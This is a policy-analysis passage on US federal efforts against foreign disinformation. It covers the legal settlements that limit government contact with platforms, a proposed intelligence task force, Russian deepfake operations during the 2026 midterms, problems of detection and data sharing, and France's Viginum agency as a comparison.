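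On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14149, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". He declared that the Biden administration had violated Americans' speech rights "under the guise of" fighting misinformation, and ordered the attorney general to investigate. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio abolished the center's successor office, announcing the decision in an opinion article in The Federalist, one of the plaintiffs. He wrote that the State Department had been complicit in censoring Americans. In September an acting under secretary, Darren Beattie, told The Daily Wire that the department was dismantling what was left of the center's work, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Prompted by NCLA’s Suit, State Dep’t Comes Clean and Ends Scheme* (2025).

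Rubio's statement carries weight as an admission by the head of the accused department, but it concerned a rival administration's conduct and carried no political risk for him. The settlements have the same problem. By 2026 the Justice Department, which was supposed to be defending the government, was calling the Texas settlement the "righting" of a "historic wrong". DiResta argues that the defendant now wanted to lose, and that neither settlement contains a judge's finding that the censorship took place. That is correct, so nobody should cite the settlements as proof. They are still binding, and their terms are a useful guide to what the center's opponents would tolerate.

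The parties to the Missouri case signed their agreement on March 23, 2026. The *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana covers the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA. For ten years, all three are barred from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress the plaintiffs' own posts, or dictating the platforms' decisions about content. They may still give companies information that the companies can use as they wish, and may say publicly that a post is wrong.

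The Texas agreement, which the judge signed on April 8, binds only the State Department but is much stricter. Until January 31, 2036, the department may not use or recommend technology to suppress the lawful speech of Americans or domestic news outlets. It also may not support fact-checking, credibility-rating or media-literacy tools intended for that purpose. It must send the two outlets a letter each year confirming that it has complied.

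The department is still largely free to work against foreign governments. It can use its own tools internally to study speech with a "direct nexus" to a foreign operation that threatens national security, and it can cooperate with allies and private groups against such threats. Much of what the GEC did abroad would therefore still be lawful if a future secretary of state resumed it.

### Whether the objection reaches the task force

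NSCAI aimed its task force at foreign sources and did not propose that the task force order companies to remove anything. This avoids the crudest form of censorship but leaves the problem of Americans who repeat foreign material. If a federal center had asked X to delete every copy of the Russian-made Bucks County video, the request would probably have covered posts by many Americans who believed the video was real.

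The task force would also have been more open to a charge of coercion than the GEC. The Fifth Circuit cleared the State Department partly because no apparent authority backed its messages. But it found that the FBI had coerced platforms, in part because the FBI is a law enforcement agency. Before the 2022 congressional election, the FBI had warned platforms about state-sponsored operations to release hacked material, and the platforms took down content in response, including posts and accounts from the United States. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling, so it no longer binds anyone. Still, the commission wanted its center to pass on warnings about foreign operations, and a joint body that included the FBI would bring the same authority to all its conversations with platforms.

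Speed makes the difficulty worse, because a center that alerted platforms within minutes would often do so before it knew whether the speaker was a Russian officer or an American voter.

The objection has much less force against the parts of the design that do not depend on platforms. When ODNI publicly attributes a video to Russia, the government is speaking for itself, which both settlements protect. The objection is also weaker against provenance tools, because the Texas agreement's definition of fact-checking excludes technology that only confirms the origin or authenticity of content. This gives provenance a legal advantage in addition to the technical reasons for which NSCAI had favored it.

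The Missouri settlement's rule that officials may inform platforms but not threaten them is probably not a sufficient safeguard. When CISA forwarded reports of false election claims, it used to tell platforms that it would not reward or punish them for their response, but the Fifth Circuit still found that the agency had probably violated the First Amendment. A stricter rule would let the task force identify specific accounts to platforms only after tying them to a foreign operation, and otherwise limit it to describing techniques, as the State Department had done. This would lose some of the speed the commission wanted.

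A dated record of every contact, open to an outside reviewer and eventually to the public, would address another part of the complaint. The plaintiffs in Murthy lost largely because they could not connect an official's message to a platform's decision. Such a record could let users show that connection and let officials who had done nothing wrong prove it. Grants need separate rules, and the Texas agreement provides some. It requires recipients of money for tools against foreign threats to accept a written ban on using it to suppress lawful domestic speech, and to make reasonable efforts to avoid doing so by accident, for example by restricting where a tool operates.

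The government has already tried internal supervision. The 2016 defense act provided for a senior official to write privacy and civil liberties guidance for the GEC and ensure the center followed it. The White House's *Delegation of Authority to the Secretary of State* (2017) gave the choice of that official to the secretary, whose department ran the center. Critics have little reason to trust that arrangement, which is why the outside reviewer matters.

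Some opponents would reject the task force even with all of these rules, because they do not want federal officials deciding which political arguments serve a foreign power. Others might accept it if the rules were hard to undo. The settlements cannot ensure that, since neither covers ODNI or the FBI and both expire in 2036. Congress would have to write the rules into the law that gave the task force its powers.

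## Whether a central task force could work

A task force could follow every free-speech rule and still be ineffective. Supporters of a central body argue that federal agencies each hold different information about the same foreign campaigns and need someone to combine it quickly. Skeptics doubt that another office would have the power or the data to do that. The weeks before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026 provided evidence for both views, because by then the government had dismantled much of its earlier effort against foreign disinformation.

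### The case for one center

In December 2021, nine months after NSCAI's report, another congressional commission reached a similar conclusion. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Countering Disinformation in the United States* (2021) described federal work against disinformation as lacking strategy, coordination and priorities, with no department clearly in charge. The State, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments all had programs, as did the FBI and ODNI.

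Foreign campaigns span the responsibilities of several agencies. Suppose a Russian network pays an American influencer to post a fake video about a Senate candidate. An intelligence agency may know who ordered it, the FBI can investigate the payment, the Treasury can freeze the sponsor's assets, and state officials may have to answer worried voters. A shared center could bring these efforts together sooner, as it might have done in the Bucks County case.

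More recent calls to rebuild cite the government's stated policy. In *How the US Can Fight Foreign Malign Influence*, Lesser and Riofrio (2026) pointed to the National Security Strategy of late 2025, which presents the fight against foreign influence as a way to "protect our own sovereignty". They argued that the government had to rebuild capabilities it had shut down over the past year. They also wrote that no earlier strategy had taken the threat as seriously, though Trump's first strategy, in 2017, had already called US efforts "tepid and fragmented". Neither strategy committed the government to a particular institution.

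Most people who want the government to do more have not asked for NSCAI's task force. The Solarium commissioners doubted that any "single federal entity" should be responsible for the problem. Their seven recommendations divided the work among several organizations. The Department of Homeland Security would monitor foreign disinformation, states and nonprofit centers would get grants, and some federal body would enforce transparency rules for platforms. Georgetown University's *Breaking the Cycle* proposes public resilience, platform transparency and more diplomacy abroad. In *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, a review of progress on the Solarium proposals, Ma and Montgomery (2025) wanted CISA's staff and budget restored.

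### Power, definition and trust

Congress tried central coordination in the related field of cybersecurity, with mixed results, when it created the Office of the National Cyber Director in January 2021. Ma and Montgomery credit the office, which has 85 staff, with bringing agencies together and shaping strategy. But it cannot enforce its decisions, and it can review agencies' cybersecurity budgets without being able to move the money. Its outgoing director noted in January 2025 that the office still relied more on informal authority than on legal power. A disinformation task force built on the 2019 law would start from a weaker position, because its head would be an appointee of the Director of National Intelligence rather than a Senate-confirmed official.

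Two NSCAI commissioners had raised other doubts in 2020, saying that nobody had defined the threat and nobody could foresee its next form. The lack of a definition is still a problem. The Solarium commissioners listed seven terms in common use, from "misinformation" to "information warfare", and warned that the terms describe different things that need different policies. For example, a rebuttal can answer a forged video but not a leaked email that is genuine.

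The second doubt has held up less well, at least for Russia. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who first blamed Russia for the Bucks County video, says Russia's methods are consistent. Russian operators plant a false story on social media or a fake news site, then use state media, bots and paid influencers to spread it until real people repeat it.

A center would also need people to believe it. The Solarium commissioners cited polls in which 20 percent of Americans trusted the federal government in 2020, while 63 percent trusted their state government and 72 percent their local government in 2018. A federal center might therefore do more good by giving the facts to local officials, such as county clerks, than by issuing its own rebuttals.

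The task force's independence would matter most after a disputed election. In a televised address in July 2026, Trump warned that US election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack and alleged that China had sought to influence the 2020 election. He gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026). CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react if Trump alleges* (2026) reported that by October the top Democrats on the intelligence committees had "war-gamed" their response if Trump alleged foreign interference in the midterms. They wanted to be able to reach senior intelligence officials immediately in that case, according to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026).

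A 24-hour center could meet that request. But its director would ultimately answer to the president whose claim the center had to check, and agencies that had merged their public statements into one could no longer disagree openly.

### The 2026 midterms

NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traced the spread of two fake videos that made a baseless accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. An X account that was about a month old posted them on October 20. Fifteen accounts that Linvill had identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos, and others began pasting those posts into replies to politicians and journalists. One of the videos had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea, a threat intelligence company.

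Linvill and several other research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516, the network behind the Bucks County hoax. By late Wednesday, the day after the videos appeared, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large accounts. The other two had taken down their posts.

This was one of several operations. An Associated Press story published by MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate* (2026), described videos that misused real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates. In others, deepfake celebrities told Americans not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026). Russian operatives also posted fake reports under the names of real news outlets.

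The public learned of the official view from two opposition politicians. On October 21, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner described a new classified assessment to reporters. They said that Russia was trying to hurt Democrats and weaken confidence in the vote, and that China was making targeted efforts too, according to Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*. No country appeared to be trying to hack election systems or change votes. They added that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine.

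Himes and Warner had read the intelligence, but they were describing attacks on their own party two weeks before an election, so Republican voters could easily dismiss their account. In 2024 the agencies themselves had named Russia.

The intelligence agencies were evidently still collecting information and briefing Congress. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms, top intel lawmakers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Himes and Warner said they had better access under the current Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The weak point was federal support outside Washington. A week earlier, *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that states and companies were getting less federal help. CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts and concluded that the channels for warning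 election officials were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

Restoring those channels might not require a new federal operations center. On Election Day 2024, a nonprofit, the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, ran a virtual situation room with 1,300 participants. According to Ma and Montgomery, it blocked 50 cyberattacks and helped counter bomb threats and disinformation sent by text message. The administration later cut off the center's federal funding.

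### How much AI has changed

The research company Graphika said the October videos were probably made with AI. Linvill said that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and then uses AI to swap their faces. Swapping faces improves on simple staging at little cost, though simple staging was apparently enough in Bucks County.

Foreign campaigns could reach large audiences before AI tools were common. In 2020, accounts linked to China circulated footage that purported to show a man burning ballots marked for Trump. The Solarium commissioners, who did not attribute the footage to AI, reported that it received more than 1.2 million views. This shows that a simple fake could reach as many people as a sophisticated one. The view count covers an unknown period, so the figure cannot establish whether foreign videos now spread faster or slower.

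AI has probably had a clearer effect on the volume and range of disinformation. Graphika found that the Russian operations active in the midterms had also targeted elections in France, Germany and elsewhere during 2026. They used AI-generated audio and impersonated politicians, celebrities and media outlets. Linvill counted half a dozen other countries targeted in six months.

None of this shows that the videos changed anyone's opinion. View counts don't show how many people watched, partly because some viewers were bots, and people who already disliked the candidate were probably more likely to see and share the accusation. Linvill doubts that such videos convert people: "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever." He thinks they reinforce existing beliefs. Alethea's founder, Lisa Kaplan, thinks late posts are meant to affect turnout by stirring anger or fear, which a survey of opinions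 could miss.

AI can persuade people in experiments, where conditions favor persuasion more than a social media feed does. Kobi Hackenburg of the UK's AI Security Institute and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 on experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Filling the conversation with factual claims increased persuasion much more, although the more persuasive systems tended to be less accurate.

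These results only partly support NSCAI's fear. A conversational system can shift opinions considerably, but the personal tailoring that worried the commission contributed little. The participants had also agreed to spend several minutes talking with a machine, whereas a foreign operator has to find strangers who will do the same.

Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, concluded that generative AI had not caused the catastrophe some people feared in the 2024 election, but cautioned against taking this as a sign of stability. Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, reported that a classified intelligence review found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in that election, although Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns. Neither finding rules out small effects in close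 races, but they make it hard to justify a large new agency by pointing to past damage from AI campaigns.

### Detection and attribution

Researchers identified the October operation quickly, and mostly without having to prove that the videos were synthetic. The original account was new and had few followers, and X had publicly flagged that the account might be using a proxy to hide its location. The bots and large accounts involved had worked together before, and the videos fitted Storm-1516's style. As AI improves, such evidence remains useful longer than visual flaws do, because even a perfect fake has to be spread through accounts.

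But it was too slow to stop the video from spreading. Alethea counted 857,000 views in the first 24 hours alone, and X's suspensions came on the second day. The method also works best against a network that researchers already know. A new group would have no record to match, and another country could copy Storm-1516's habits to put the blame on Russia.

Intelligence agencies could help most in those cases. A platform can see log-ins and devices on its own service, and outside researchers can mostly see public posts. Neither can intercept a Russian official's instructions to a contractor or recruit someone inside the operation. One of the three large accounts had solicited paid partnerships on X, and outsiders can't distinguish a post that Russia bought from one its author believes. Financial records or intercepted messages could show which posts were paid for, which would also help a center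 avoid treating a sincere American as a foreign agent.

Agencies often cannot publish their evidence without revealing how they got it, so a center would still depend on companies and researchers for evidence it could show the public.

### Whether companies would share their data

Congress planned for this problem in 2019. The section of law after the one that authorized the FMIC provided for a Social Media Data and Threat Analysis Center at an independent nonprofit organization. Companies and the center would decide together which data to open to researchers, and the center would develop ways to pass government information back to the companies. The current text, in govinfo's *Title 50*, also requires the center to publish a quarterly report on foreign campaigns and to report to Congress at least 90 days before each federal general election.

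The center apparently never opened. In the 2019 law, Congress wrote that the Director of National Intelligence "may" help set it up. In January 2021 Congress changed "may" to "shall", set a deadline of June 1, 2021, and allowed the Director to spend up to $30 million on the center. That December, the Solarium commissioners noted that policymakers were still debating where to put it. In the defense act for fiscal year 2023, Congress asked the Director for a plan to get it running. Ma and Montgomery found that, as of October 2025, no Director had submitted one.

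This was a failure by the government, so it is weak evidence about whether companies would have taken part. Some other evidence suggests they would have. Several had given data to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and independent analysts used it to confirm that networks linked to the Kremlin existed. General Paul Nakasone, then director of the National Security Agency, called the resulting reports "very, very helpful". The reports informed military cyber operations to protect the 2018 midterms.

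Those companies had Congress's full attention after 2016, however, and the 2019 law gave the center no power to make them cooperate. Its director could only report each year on how well they were cooperating and recommend new legislation. The law also required the director to propose any protection from lawsuits that companies and researchers would need.

Companies have more reason to be cautious now. In its August 2025 case against the FMIC, ODNI cited a "multi-year relationship" between the center and social media companies as evidence that officials might have used intelligence against Americans. A company that shares data with one administration can expect the next one to investigate it for doing so. Companies also became more cautious in cybersecurity after the Trump administration abolished an advisory council that had given them a legal framework for sharing information. Ma and Montgomery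 report that operators of critical infrastructure pulled back from sharing information because they feared that sensitive data could become public.

Voluntary promises have a poor record too. Issue One's *flood the gap* notes that Meta, X, TikTok and YouTube have pledged to label state-backed accounts but often fail to. It recommends a law that would give vetted academic and nonprofit researchers access to platform data. Companies would then not have to choose whether to cooperate with a particular administration, and the data would go to researchers instead of the task force.

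### France's narrower agency

France has a central body, Viginum, that does part of what NSCAI wanted. The government created it in July 2021 within the national security secretariat that serves the prime minister. Its analysts look for foreign interference online using publicly accessible content, and they cannot order platforms to remove anything. A campaign counts as foreign interference only if it meets four conditions: foreign involvement, plainly false or misleading content, large-scale artificial or automated distribution, and a threat to the nation's fundamental interests. An outside ethics and scientific committee monitors the work.

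This definition is narrower than the American one, which does not require false content. Analysts can start to apply the American definition by looking at how a story spreads, but they still have to establish foreign involvement.

In May 2025 Viginum also published a technical report on 77 operations by the Storm-1516 network. The report gave journalists and other governments a detailed record to check new videos against, but it did not stop the network. Graphika and other researchers were still tracking its operators in 2026, when Russian operations again targeted French elections. Viginum shows that a government can run a central office with a clear definition and outside supervision, but it manages this by doing much less than NSCAI proposed. It does not direct other agencies, and its analysts do not need the platforms' private data.
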